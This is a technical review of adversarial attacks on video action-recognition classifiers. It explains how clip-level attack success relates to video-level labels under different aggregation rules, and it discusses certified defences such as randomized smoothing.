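# From Clips to Whole Videos: When Adversarial Attacks on Short Frame Stacks Also Fool the Video Classifier

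## How a video classifier turns clips into one decision

Action recognition is the task of labeling a video with what the people in it are doing, such as "rowing" or "playing violin". It is used in content moderation, sports analysis, surveillance and fall detection in care homes. Researchers mostly compare systems on public collections of short videos, including UCF-101, which has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, and Kinetics-400, which has roughly 260,000 in 400 classes. The classifiers are neural networks, and memory limits how many frames they can process together, so most of them score one short run of frames, called a clip, at a time. A separate aggregation rule then turns the scores of several clips into one label for the video.

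An adversarial attack slightly alters the pixels to make the classifier get the label wrong. Attack designers often work on single clips, because the network takes a clip as input, and report a clip-level success rate, the share of correctly classified clips whose label the attack changes. Whoever runs the classifier needs the video-level success rate, the same share counted over whole videos. The two rates can differ, as can accuracy at the two levels. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) measured 74.01% accuracy on single clips and 80.96% on whole videos with the same network. Averaging lets correct clips outweigh wrong ones, so an attack that fools some clips may still fail to change the video's label.

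### One video, start to finish

A UCF-101 video of average length, 7.2 seconds, has 180 frames of 320 × 240 pixels at 25 frames per second. The system that Inkawhich and colleagues built keeps 12 frames per second, which leaves about 86. It divides these into non-overlapping clips of 11 frames each. This gives seven clips, and the classifier does not use the remaining nine frames.

The network in this system does not take the frames themselves. It takes optical flow, a field that gives for every pixel the horizontal and vertical displacement that carries it to its place in the next frame. Eleven frames have ten gaps between them, so each clip yields ten flow fields of two components, or 20 input channels. Work based on optical flow calls such a clip a stack. The network turns each stack into 101 raw scores, the logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits $z(c)$ into probabilities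 that sum to 1:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{z(c)}}{\sum_j e^{z(j)}}$$

The system averages the seven sets of probabilities, and the class with the highest average becomes the label of the video.

Flow stacks come from the two-stream network in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). One stream classifies single frames by appearance, and the other classifies flow stacks by motion. The system then fuses the two streams' softmax scores by averaging them or by feeding both sets into a support vector machine (a simple trained classifier). The system therefore combines scores twice, across clips and across streams. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only the motion stream. They argued that fooling it compromises the entire model because it is the more accurate stream (83.7% against 73.0% on UCF-101 in the 2014 network), but they did not run the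 fused model. The fused score can still favour the true class if the appearance stream is confident in it.

### Which clips the system draws

When clips don't overlap, each frame belongs to exactly one clip, so an attacker can treat each clip as a separate problem. This is the easiest case for the attacker, but most published systems sample clips differently.

Simonyan and Zisserman take 25 equally spaced frames from a video. They crop the four corners and the centre of each frame, add the mirror image of each crop, and average the scores over the resulting 250 inputs. The motion stream follows much the same procedure, with a flow stack at each position. In a 180-frame video, the positions are about seven frames apart and each stack spans 11 frames, so neighbouring stacks share about four. A change to one of those shared frames alters two clips at once, and it has to move both clips' scores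 in the direction the attacker wants.

Ten clips later became the usual number. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, sample ten clips evenly from the full video, compute softmax scores for each, and average them. Their standard clip has 32 frames, taken by keeping every other frame from 64 consecutive ones. They apply the network to the whole frame, with its shorter side scaled to 256 pixels. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, approximate the whole frame with three crops of 256 × 256 pixels. Ten clips with three crops each make 30 "views" per video, and the system averages their softmax scores. They describe using ten clips as already common practice, and their comparison table lists older systems that used 115 or 250 views.

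An attack computed on one centre-cropped clip covers one of the 30 views completely and some of the others in part, because the views overlap in both time and space. A ten-second video has about 300 frames. Ten 64-frame windows spaced evenly across it start about 26 frames apart, so a frame in the middle of the video falls inside two or three of them. A widescreen frame scaled to a height of 256 pixels is about 455 pixels wide, so a perturbation confined to the central crop still covers just over 60% of the left and right crops.

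A live stream has no full length to sample from. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement as a sliding window that moves along the stream by a fixed number of frames, called the stride. The paper's target was C3D, a network that takes 16 consecutive frames of 112 × 112 pixels. Each frame appears in 16 successive windows with a stride of 1, but in only one with a stride of 16. The attacker may know the clip length but not the frame at which each clip starts, which matters a good deal.

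Other systems spread a few samples over the whole video. In *Temporal Segment Networks*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2016) reasoned that dense sampling wastes computation because consecutive frames are highly redundant. During training they divide the video into three equal segments, draw one short "snippet" at random from each, and compute the loss on the combined score. At test time they use the same 25 positions as the two-stream network. The network still processes each snippet separately, so a distinction between clip and video remains even though training uses the combined score.

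With the Temporal Shift Module, a clip and the whole video can be the same input. Lin, Gan and Han (2018), in *TSM*, sample a fixed number of frames from the video, eight in their main comparison, and move a quarter of the feature channels between neighbouring frames inside the network. The frames therefore influence one another before the network produces any score. If the eight frames span the video and the tester uses only one such sample, an attack's success rate on clips is also its success rate on videos. But Lin and colleagues use a single clip only when they measure efficiency. When they want accuracy, they average over ten clips on Kinetics and two on other datasets. Whether clip and video coincide for a TSM classifier therefore depends on the test protocol.

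*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of current practice. It runs 30 video classifiers, from C3D to large pretrained models such as InternVideo2, through one pipeline that decodes the video, samples clips by a fixed policy, computes logits for each clip and aggregates them into a label for the video. The two-level structure is therefore still standard in 2026. The paper doesn't give the aggregation rule or the number of clips per model, so it would be a guess to say that ten clips with three crops is still the default for the newest systems. The benchmark records the clip-sampling settings of every run, so readers judging a result for a particular recent model can check them there or in the model's own configuration.

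### Aggregation rules

Suppose the system has drawn $N$ clips, and clip $k$ has logit $z_k(c)$ and probability $p_k(c)$ for class $c$. The label is the class with the highest video score, and the rules differ in how they compute that score. In the table, $s_k(c)$ stands for either the logit or the probability.

| Rule | Video score for class $c$ |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(c)$ |
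| Mean of logits | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k z_k(c)$ |
| Majority vote | number of clips in which $c$ has the highest score |
| Maximum | largest $s_k(c)$ over all clips |
| Weighted mean | $\sum_k w_k\, s_k(c)$, with learned or computed weights $w_k$ |
| Top-K pooling | mean of the K largest values of $s_k(c)$ |
| Smoothed score curve | $p_k(c)$ smoothed over neighbouring windows, one value per moment |
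| Recurrent pooling | output of a recurrent network that takes the clips' features in order |

The first two rows are different methods, although they look interchangeable. Non-local networks and SlowFast average probabilities, while temporal segment networks average logits and then apply softmax. The second method is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the clip probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1. A near-zero value lowers a geometric mean sharply, so one clip that all but rules out the true class reduces that class's score more than it would under an average of probabilities. A full description of a system therefore specifies whether it averages probabilities or logits.

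The architectures described above all label a video by combining scores from its clips, not by majority vote. The scores retain the classifier's confidence in each clip's label, which a vote would discard.

Taking the maximum over clips suits videos with several labels at once. Feichtenhofer and colleagues use it on Charades, a collection of videos of household activities about 30 seconds long, where an action may fill only part of the video and one confident clip should be enough to report it. To hide an action, an attacker therefore has to suppress it in every clip, but to insert a false one, the attacker may need to change only one clip. Untrimmed video also has long irrelevant stretches. To handle these, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, take the maximum over snippets inside each short window, then combine the windows by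 top-K pooling or by attention weighting, in which the model computes how much each window should count.

For a live stream, the classifier produces one score curve per class as the window moves, smooths the curves to remove noise, and reads off the current action. There is no single final label, so "video-level success" needs its own definition. Li and colleagues treat a low score for the true class in every window as sufficient for the attack to work. A brief failure in one window may disappear in the smoothing.

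Existing comparisons do not clearly show how much the choice of aggregation rule affects robustness. Plinskiy and colleagues report video-level success rates, averaged over their attacks, of 49.5% against TAdaFormer, 54.9% against the Temporal Shift Module and 58.4% against temporal segment networks, while many other models exceed 60%. They suggest that the way a model aggregates evidence over time explains more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. That may be true, but simple pooling does not reliably go with resistance, since the rate is 69.2% against C2D, whose only operations across time in its original design are pooling layers. The models also differ in training data, input size and much else, and the evaluation used 100 videos. Isolating the effect of the aggregation rule would require testing one network under several rules.

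### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is the change the attacker adds to the pixels. Its budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Plinskiy and colleagues use 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Inkawhich and colleagues test values from 0.005 to 0.035, which are about one to nine steps if they are fractions of the pixel range.

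The basic method is the gradient sign step. Let $C(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true label $y$ less probability for input $x$. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises it. The attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x C(x, y)\big)$$

The single-step attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The iterated form takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the total change back to the budget whenever it goes over. It usually finds stronger perturbations, because the gradient at the original video is a poor guide once the pixels have changed. VCR-Bench allows 20 steps for iterated attacks that use the model's gradients. Inkawhich and colleagues iterate over frames, perturbing one at a time, starting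 with the frame whose pixels have the largest average gradient, and stopping when the label changes.

Classical optical flow algorithms do not readily supply gradients, so the attacker cannot trace the loss back to the video frames. Inkawhich and colleagues solved this by estimating flow with FlowNet2, a neural network that gradients can pass through. Every frame in a stack except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, the one before it and the one after, so its gradient is the sum of both contributions.

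An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label the attacker has chosen. Li and colleagues use "target class" to mean the true action that the attacker wants the system to miss. Other actions keep their correct labels, but the attack is still untargeted in the usual sense because any wrong label for the target class will do. They also use a universal perturbation, computed once in advance and added to any video, because a live stream leaves no time to compute a new one for each clip.

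White-box attacks use the weights and gradients of the attacked model. Black-box attacks instead query the model many times and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate. In white-box attacks on video classifiers, access to the weights does not include knowledge of the sampling scheme or the aggregation rule unless the paper says so. For example, the attacker in the threat model of Li and colleagues knows the network and its training data but not where the clips begin.

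### Two meanings of transfer

In the literature on adversarial examples, "transfer" nearly always means that a perturbation computed on a surrogate model also fools a model with different weights or a different design. In transfer from clip to video, the network stays the same, but the
choice of frames in each clip and the way the system combines the scores change.

An attack's success against other models implies little about its success on whole videos, and vice versa. A perturbation that fools five different networks on the clip it was computed for may not change the video label once that clip is averaged with nine clean ones, and a perturbation that changes the video label in one system every time may have no effect on a second network. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the two separately. They ran the video-level test only on the FlowNet2 system whose gradients they had, and they tested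 unfamiliar models only on single frame stacks. Neither experiment shows how often a perturbation computed on one model changes the final video label of another.

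## Calculating the video decision from clip scores

A clip-level success rate measures only how often the top class changed. The video label depends on how far the scores moved and toward which class, so it can be calculated from the clip scores but not from the success rate alone.

Take the mean of probabilities, the rule that non-local networks and SlowFast use. Let $y$ be the true class and $c$ a wrong one. The margin of clip $k$ against $c$ is

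$$m_k(c) = p_k(y) - p_k(c)$$

and the video's margin against $c$ is the average of these over the $N$ clips. The video label is wrong when that average is negative for at least one wrong class. Dividing by $N$ never changes a sign, so (ties aside) the attack succeeds on the video exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k(c) < 0 \quad \text{for some } c \neq y$$

An attack fools a clip when any wrong class has a negative margin there, and that class can differ from clip to clip. It fools the video only when the margins of a single wrong class sum to less than zero across all the clips. The size of each margin therefore matters for the video, since a clip where the true class scores 0.01 below the wrong class counts as a full success in the clip-level rate but lowers the sum by only 0.01.

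The sum also includes clips that the network misclassifies without any attack, although the clip-level success rate excludes them. In the UCF-101 system of Inkawhich and colleagues, these were about 26% of clips, or 1.8 of the seven clips in an average video. If those errors favour the same class as the attack, the attacker needs a smaller change in the sum to change the video decision.

### Fooling every clip, and fooling only one

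If the same wrong class scores highest in every clip, it also scores highest for the video under the mean, a vote or the maximum. Its mean is higher because it outscores each rival in every clip. In a vote, it gets all $N$ votes. Its maximum is higher because it outscores each rival even in the clip where that rival scores highest. Much the same reasoning covers mean logits, top-K pooling, and weighted means whose weights are non-negative and the same for all classes. It does not cover recurrent pooling, because a recurrent network combines features and could in principle return any label.

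A targeted attack that succeeds on every clip of a video therefore succeeds on the video. An untargeted attack may not. In this example it fools all three clips, each toward a different class:

| | True class | Class A | Class B | Class C | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clip 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clip 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
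| Mean | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The clip-level success rate is 100%, but the video label is still correct by a wide margin. The distribution of the leftover probability doesn't change this result. Even if class A received all of the remaining 0.15 in each of clips 2 and 3, its mean would reach only 0.25.

Only rules that average clip scores can preserve the correct video label in this way. In a vote, the true class gets no votes if every clip is misclassified. The label also changes under the maximum rule, because a wrong class outscores the true class even in the clip where the true class gets its highest score.

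With more clips, the true class can win with a low score. Suppose that ten attacked clips each give it 0.10 and give 0.85 to a different wrong class, with the last 0.05 spread thinly over the rest. The true class still leads, averaging 0.10 against roughly 0.085 for each of those wrong classes. Ten different wrong answers would be unusual, because clips of one scene probably shift toward the same few similar-looking actions. A more realistic worry is an attack that stops as soon as the clip's label changes, because it leaves the true class a close second in every clip.

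The opposite can also happen. Suppose that a video has five clips and the attacker alters one. The four clean clips give the true class 0.55 and one wrong class 0.40, and the attacked clip gives them 0.02 and 0.97. The averages are

$$\frac{4(0.55) + 0.02}{5} = 0.444 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4(0.40) + 0.97}{5} = 0.514$$

so the label changes although the attack fooled only 20% of the clips. In terms of margins, the clean clips contribute $4 \times 0.15 = 0.60$ and the attacked clip contributes −0.95. A majority vote would keep the correct label by four to one. The maximum would not, since 0.97 is the highest score anywhere in the video.

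### How much damage a few clips can do

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no attack can push a clip's margin below −1. This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does to the affected clips, even replacing their frames entirely. If the attacker alters $a$ clips, the label holds whenever

$$\sum_{k\ \text{not attacked}} m_k(c) > a \quad \text{for every } c \neq y$$

With one attacked clip in ten, the other nine margins have to sum to more than 1, so an average margin above 1/9 on those nine is enough. In general, the average over the unattacked clips has to exceed $a/(N-a)$:

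| Attacked clips | 7 clips in the video | 10 clips | 25 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | no guarantee | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 5 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.25 |

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker can alter half of the clips, because the average margin would have to exceed 1. If the evaluator doesn't know which clips the attacker will choose, the safe procedure is to leave out the $a$ clips with the largest margins for each wrong class and check the rest.

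An attacked clip here is any clip with an altered frame. If a ten-second video is divided into ten overlapping 64-frame clips, changing one frame near the middle can therefore raise the required average from 0.11 to 0.25 or 0.43.

Averaging logits puts no such limit on a single clip's influence, because logits are unbounded. If nine clips each favour the true class over a wrong class by 5 logits, a tenth clip that favours the wrong class by 46 outweighs their total of 45. After conversion to probabilities, leads of 10 and 46 for the wrong class would be nearly equivalent, since both leave the true class close to zero. In an average of logits, the lead of 46 counts more than four times as much.

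Evidence from images suggests that attacks make use of this. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined ResNet-50, an image network that averages logits from many overlapping regions to produce its final scores. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, an adversarial patch covering 3% of each image's pixels raised the share of wrong regional predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, yet the network misclassified 99.1% of the images. Plots of the regional logits on the larger ImageNet collection showed extremely large values for the wrong class. The parallel with video clips is only partial, because ResNet-50's regions are so large that one small patch reaches most of them.

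One remedy is to limit the scores before averaging them. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for object detectors, bounds feature values so that a few corrupted ones have limited influence on the result. If a video system restricted its logits to a range of width $h$, an attacked clip's margin could not fall below $-h$, and the guarantee would hold again with $ah$ in place of $a$.

Xiang and colleagues went further with robust masking. For each class, their system discards the group of neighbouring regions with the highest total score and sums the rest. They proved that 89.0% of ImageNette images would keep the correct label under any patch covering 1% of the pixels, with 95.2% accuracy on clean images. The equivalent for a video would be to discard each class's highest-scoring clip. In the five-clip example, the true class would then total $3(0.55) + 0.02 = 1.67$ and the wrong class $4(0.40)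 = 1.60$, so the label would survive. Xiang and colleagues tested masking only on images, and its effect on a video system's clean accuracy is an open question.

If the clips vote, each attacked clip shrinks the true class's lead by at most two, because it can take one vote from that class and give it to a rival. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this to images by classifying vertical bands of pixels separately and counting the results as votes. A patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m + s - 1$ bands of width $s$, so it cannot change the label if the lead is at least twice that number, subject to a rule for ties. The method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against patches of 5 × 5 pixels, with 83.8% clean accuracy.

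The same count works for frames in a sliding window. With 16-frame windows and a stride of 1, one altered frame is in 16 windows, so a lead of more than 32 votes is safe. A 300-frame video has 285 such windows. With a stride of 16, it has 18 windows and the altered frame is in one of them, so a lead of more than two votes is safe. The required lead is about 11% of the votes in both cases.

Voting withstands attacks better when a video has many weak but correct clips, and averaging does better when it has a few very confident ones. If ten clips each score the correct class 0.40 and another class 0.35, the vote is ten to zero and survives any four attacked clips, while a single attacked clip can overturn the mean. If six clips instead score 0.95 against 0.03 and the other four score 0.45 against 0.50, the vote is six to four, and two attacked clips can reverse it. The mean survives any two,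 because the remaining margins sum to at least 3.48 and two attacked clips can subtract at most 2.

### Turning a clip rate into a video rate

A published result often gives only the clip-level success rate, without the scores. Estimating the video-level rate then takes assumptions about how the successes fall. The simplest model is a vote over five clips in which every fooled clip goes to the same wrong class and each clip falls independently with probability $r$. The video label changes if at least three clips fall:

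$$P(\text{video fooled}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j} r^j (1-r)^{5-j}$$

A clip rate of 65% gives a video rate of 76.5%, and a clip rate of 35% gives 23.5%. Voting makes the more common clip outcome even more likely for the video, and adding clips increases this effect. With 25 independent clips, the same clip rates give video rates of about 94% and 6%.

Full correlation is the other extreme, where the attack fools either all of a video's clips or none of them. The video rate then equals the clip rate, at 65% or 35%, however many clips the system uses. If half of the videos behave this way and the clips in the other half are independent, the video rates are 70.7% and 29.3%.

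Attacks on clips from the same real video are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. The clips come from one scene, go through one network, and may share frames. With a universal perturbation, they also receive the same added pattern. Some videos are easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in those videos.

Without an assumption about how fooled clips cluster within videos, the clip rate gives only a wide range for the share of video labels that change. A 35% rate over five clips means an average of 1.75 fooled clips per video. This changes 58% of video labels if the fooled clips come in threes, but none if no video has more than two. At a 65% rate, between 42% and 100% of labels change. These limits assume that all five clips were classified correctly before the attack and that the fooled clips in a video agree on a class. If they disagree, the true class can still win with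 only two of the five votes.

Averaging probabilities can produce results that differ even more from the clip rate, as the three-clip and five-clip examples showed. A reliable estimate requires the number of fooled clips in each video and, for averaging rules, the clip scores as well.

### Attacking clips separately or together

The clip scores depend on how the attacker computes the perturbation. The attacker can raise the loss of each clip separately, or aggregate the clip scores and raise the loss of the resulting video score. Plinskiy and colleagues list the level at which an attack optimises (clip or video) and the aggregation step among the protocol choices that make published robustness figures hard to compare.

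For the mean of probabilities, the two approaches are closer than they sound. Write the loss as the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The gradient of the video loss is then a weighted average of the clip gradients:

$$\nabla\Big[-\log \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(y)\Big] = \sum_k \frac{p_k(y)}{\sum_j p_j(y)}\ \nabla\big[-\log p_k(y)\big]$$

The weights are largest for the clips in which the true class still scores well. A joint attack therefore focuses more on the clips that still support the correct label than on those where the true class already scores poorly.

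The gradient sign step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. If clips don't overlap, each pixel belongs to exactly one clip, and multiplying that clip's gradient by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. The joint and separate attacks then move every pixel in the same direction, so they produce the same perturbation if they use the same number of steps and the same budget per pixel.

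A real difference appears in four situations:

- The attack stops early. An attack on separate clips that stops when each label changes can end at 0.40 against 0.45, which may not be enough for the video. A joint attack continues until the video label changes.
- The loss involves a wrong class. Separate attacks may each pursue the nearest wrong class for their own clip. A joint attack can pick one class $c$ and drive down the sum of $m_k(c)$ directly.
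- The clips share a budget, such as a limit on the number of altered frames. A joint attack can spend it where the sum of margins falls fastest.
- The clips overlap, so that one frame affects several scores.

With mean logits, the attacker has to do almost nothing extra to coordinate the clips. The derivative of the video loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is the same in every clip, so the attack pushes all the clips toward whichever wrong class currently leads in the video. A vote count is harder to attack directly because it changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use the clip margins instead.

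Perturbations computed separately for two overlapping clips generally give the shared frames different values, but the video file can hold only one set. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) distinguishes an attacker who can perturb each item in a stream only once from one who can perturb it afresh for every window that contains it. The second is at least as strong as the first. Someone who edits a video before the system cuts it into clips is the first kind of attacker. A test that attacks overlapping clips separately and then averages their scores assumes the second kind, so its video-level success rate may be too high.

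A joint attack takes no more computation per step than separate attacks on the same clips, since both need one forward and one backward pass per clip. Twenty steps over 30 views take 600 pairs of passes, compared with 20 for an attack on one clip. Memory need not be an obstacle, because the attacker can compute the weights first and then add up the gradients one clip at a time.

### Certificates for the averaged label

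The attacked-clip guarantee allows unlimited changes to a few clips. Most attacks do the reverse and make small changes to all of them, which calls for a different kind of proof. One widely used method is randomized smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for it. If the top label appears with probability at least $p_A > 1/2$, no perturbation of length up to

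$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The proof requires nothing of the network, so the "classifier" inside it can be an entire pipeline of clips and averaging.

Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth-Reduce*, applied this to a video classifier. Theirs was a 3D ResNeXt-101 network that splits a video into non-overlapping chunks of 16 frames, or 8 in some runs, and averages the chunk logits. They retrained it on UCF-101 with noisy frames, and it reached about 86% accuracy on clean videos. Their procedure works as follows:

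1. Sample several overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames from the video.
2. Make noisy copies of each sub-video.
3. Run the classifier on every copy, averaging over the four or eight 16-frame chunks inside it.
4. Combine the scores of the sub-videos by their mean or maximum, which gives one label for each set of noisy copies.
5. Count the labels and compute the certified radius from the share of the most frequent one.

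Joshi and colleagues reported the certified accuracies for UCF-101 only as curves. Both versions of Smooth-Reduce had higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, and averaging certified larger radii than taking the maximum. Longer sub-videos and longer chunks also helped. They describe the certified radii as still somewhat low, and well below those they obtained for images.

Gaussian noise often caused what they call catastrophic losses of accuracy, as did an early attempt to use single chunks in place of sub-videos. Memory limits restricted them to 1,000 noisy samples for certification, compared with 100,000 for images. The top label was also less dominant under noise than for images, and its scores varied more. They suspect that 3D networks are hard to train against noise.

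The sample count alone caps the radius. Even if all 1,000 samples agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ at their stated failure probability of 0.001% is about 0.989, which gives a radius of roughly $2.3\sigma$. Their largest $\sigma$ was 1.0, so the radius is at most about 2.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and frames are 112 × 112 pixels, C3D's input size, a 64-frame sub-video has 2.4 million values. A perturbation of length 2.3 spread evenly over them changes each by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The budget in VCR-Bench is eight steps, so a certificate of this kind guarantees almost nothing against the attacks that researchers usually run on video.

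The radii may also be too large for the original video. Joshi and colleagues apply the theorem of Cohen and colleagues unchanged to their combined classifier, but their algorithm draws separate noise for each overlapping sub-video. A pixel in four sub-videos therefore enters the noisy input four times, as does any change to it. The theorem limits the length of the change to that enlarged input, so the radius it supports for the original video could be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the overlap, or two when the overlap is four.

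A separate claim concerns the chance that a certificate is wrong. Joshi and colleagues write that if each of $k$ sub-classifiers (the network applied to one sub-video or image patch) fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the combination fails with probability at most $\alpha/k$. They take this to mean that the method needs $k$ times fewer samples. The proof in their appendix assumes that the failures are independent and that averaging scores is equivalent to a majority vote. It then arrives at a different bound:

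$$\alpha_1 \le e^{-k\alpha}(2e\alpha)^{k/2}$$

With ten sub-classifiers and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is far below $\alpha/k$. With four it is 0.0028, slightly above the claimed 0.0025, and with two it is 0.053, worse than a single sub-classifier.

Both assumptions are doubtful for video. Separate noise draws make the sampling errors independent, but the sub-videos share frames and pass through the same network, so a perturbation that fools the network on one will often fool it on others. If all the sub-videos fail together, the failure probability stays at $\alpha$. The five-clip example also shows that an average can be wrong when the majority is right. Joshi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images with equal numbers of samples, and Smooth-Reduce certified larger radii. That comparison supports the method's practical value but doesn't test the failure probability.

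In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, which predates Smooth-Reduce, Wu and Kwiatkowska bounded the perturbations that a video network can withstand by searching over changes to the optical flow. They framed the search as a cooperative game in which one player picks a flow field and the other picks which of its dimensions to alter. Their method covers networks that pass image features through a recurrent network, and they evaluated it on UCF-101.

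There appears to be no later certificate for a label averaged over many clips. Kumar and colleagues come close in form, since they bound the average performance of a sliding-window model over a whole stream. For windows of $w$ items and an average perturbation of length $\epsilon$ per item, performance falls by at most

$$w \cdot \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the Gauss error function. The system needs only one noisy sample per prediction, which matters because *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the main weakness of smoothing. But Kumar and colleagues tested it on speech and motion-sensor data, with attacks on windows of two items. For a 16-frame window, the bound is informative only if the average perturbation per frame stays below about $0.16\sigma$.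 It also limits the share of correct predictions over time and does not guarantee the label of any particular video.

Formal verification tools compute every output that a network can produce for a given set of inputs. *NNV3* (2026) describes one that handles networks with 3D convolution and pooling layers, such as C3D and I3D, though the number of input values in a video makes the calculation hard to scale. C3D's input is a single 16-frame clip. A proof about clips extends to the whole video more readily than a successful attack on clips does. If the tool proves that the true class keeps the highest score in every clip, the video label is safe under averaging, voting and the maximum, by the same argument that applied to a shared wrong class. If it proves this for only some of the clips, a vote can still be safe, but proving that an average is safe also requires a lower limit on the margins.

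Verification also depends on which perturbations the evaluator allows. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, object that the usual norm-based perturbation sets assume an adversary who can add noise to every frame. If the adversary can alter only a few frames, clips without altered frames keep their clean scores, so the evaluator needs worst-case margins only for the rest.

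## Running a clip attack through the whole video

Only one experiment, which Inkawhich and colleagues released as a preprint in 2018, appears to measure the same attacks on the same classifier for both stacks and whole videos. The two success rates never differ by more than three percentage points, and Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that stack results are "a good indication of an attack's capabilities at the video level". That is fair for the system they tested, but whether it holds for another system depends on why the two rates were so close, which their results only partly explain.

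### The classifier and its gradient

The attacked model is the motion stream described earlier, in which FlowNet2 estimates the flow and the image network ResNet-152 classifies it. Inkawhich and colleagues first fine-tuned FlowNet2 for six epochs to imitate TV-L1, a classical flow algorithm. They then computed the flow for all of UCF-101, capped displacements at 20 pixels, and trained the ResNet on the result. The usual UCF-101 split has 9,537 training and 3,783 test videos, according to Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, so one percentage point of video accuracy is about 38 test videos.

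To find out how to change the frames, the attacker has to carry the gradient back through both networks. Number the frames of a stack $i_0$ to $i_{10}$, and let $X_n$ be the flow from frame $i_n$ to frame $i_{n+1}$. Backpropagation through the ResNet gives $g_n$, the gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to the flow field $X_n$. Backpropagation through FlowNet2 gives two matrices of derivatives for each frame $i_n$: $A_n$ for its effect on the flow field before it, $X_{n-1}$, and $B_n$ for its effect on the one after it, $X_n$. The chain rule combines them:

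$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial i_n} = g_{n-1} A_n + g_n B_n$$

The first frame of the stack has only the second term, and the last frame has only the first. The system never computes the flow from the last frame of one stack to the first frame of the next. Two stacks of the same video therefore share no frames or flow fields, so an attack on one doesn't change the scores of the other.

### Three attacks within the same pixel budget

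All three attacks change frames by the gradient sign step. They differ in which frames they alter and in how often they recompute the gradient:

- *One-shot* alters all 11 frames at once, using a single gradient.
- *Iterative-saliency* alters one frame at a time, checks the label after each, and stops when the label changes or no frames remain. All the changes come from the gradient of the original stack.
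- *Iterative-saliency-RG*, where RG stands for "refresh gradient", recomputes the gradient after every altered frame that fails to change the label. It can take up to 11 backward passes.

The iterative attacks choose frames by their saliency, which is the average size of the gradient over the $H \times W$ pixels of the frame:

$$S_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial i_n}[h][w]\right|$$

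The refreshed attack also recomputes this ranking each time, but it never alters the same frame twice. None of the three attacks changes any pixel by more than $\epsilon$, so it is fair to compare them at the same $\epsilon$. The values of $\epsilon$ are probably fractions of the pixel range, because a change of 0.005 on the 0-to-255 scale would disappear when rounded.

If the iterative-saliency attack perturbs all 11 frames, the result is the same as the one-shot perturbation. It therefore fools every stack that one-shot fools, plus some whose label changes partway through and would have changed back if the attack had continued. It lowers stack accuracy by at most about two percentage points more than one-shot does.

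Refreshing the gradient makes a much larger difference. At the smallest budget, 0.005, it reduces stack accuracy to 3.80%, compared with 25.25% without refreshing. The weaker attacks do most of their damage at this budget and gain little from a larger one. A likely reason is that the original gradient becomes a poor guide once some frames have changed. Inkawhich and colleagues, who noticed the pattern, suggested instead that many stacks lie close to a decision boundary and most of the others lie far from it, but the refreshed attack fools most of those others within the same budget. Kinfu and Vidal found something similar to the gradient problem in a network that takes ordinary colour frames. With a budget of 8, the iterated gradient sign attack raised the loss most with steps of about 1.8 and less with larger ones.

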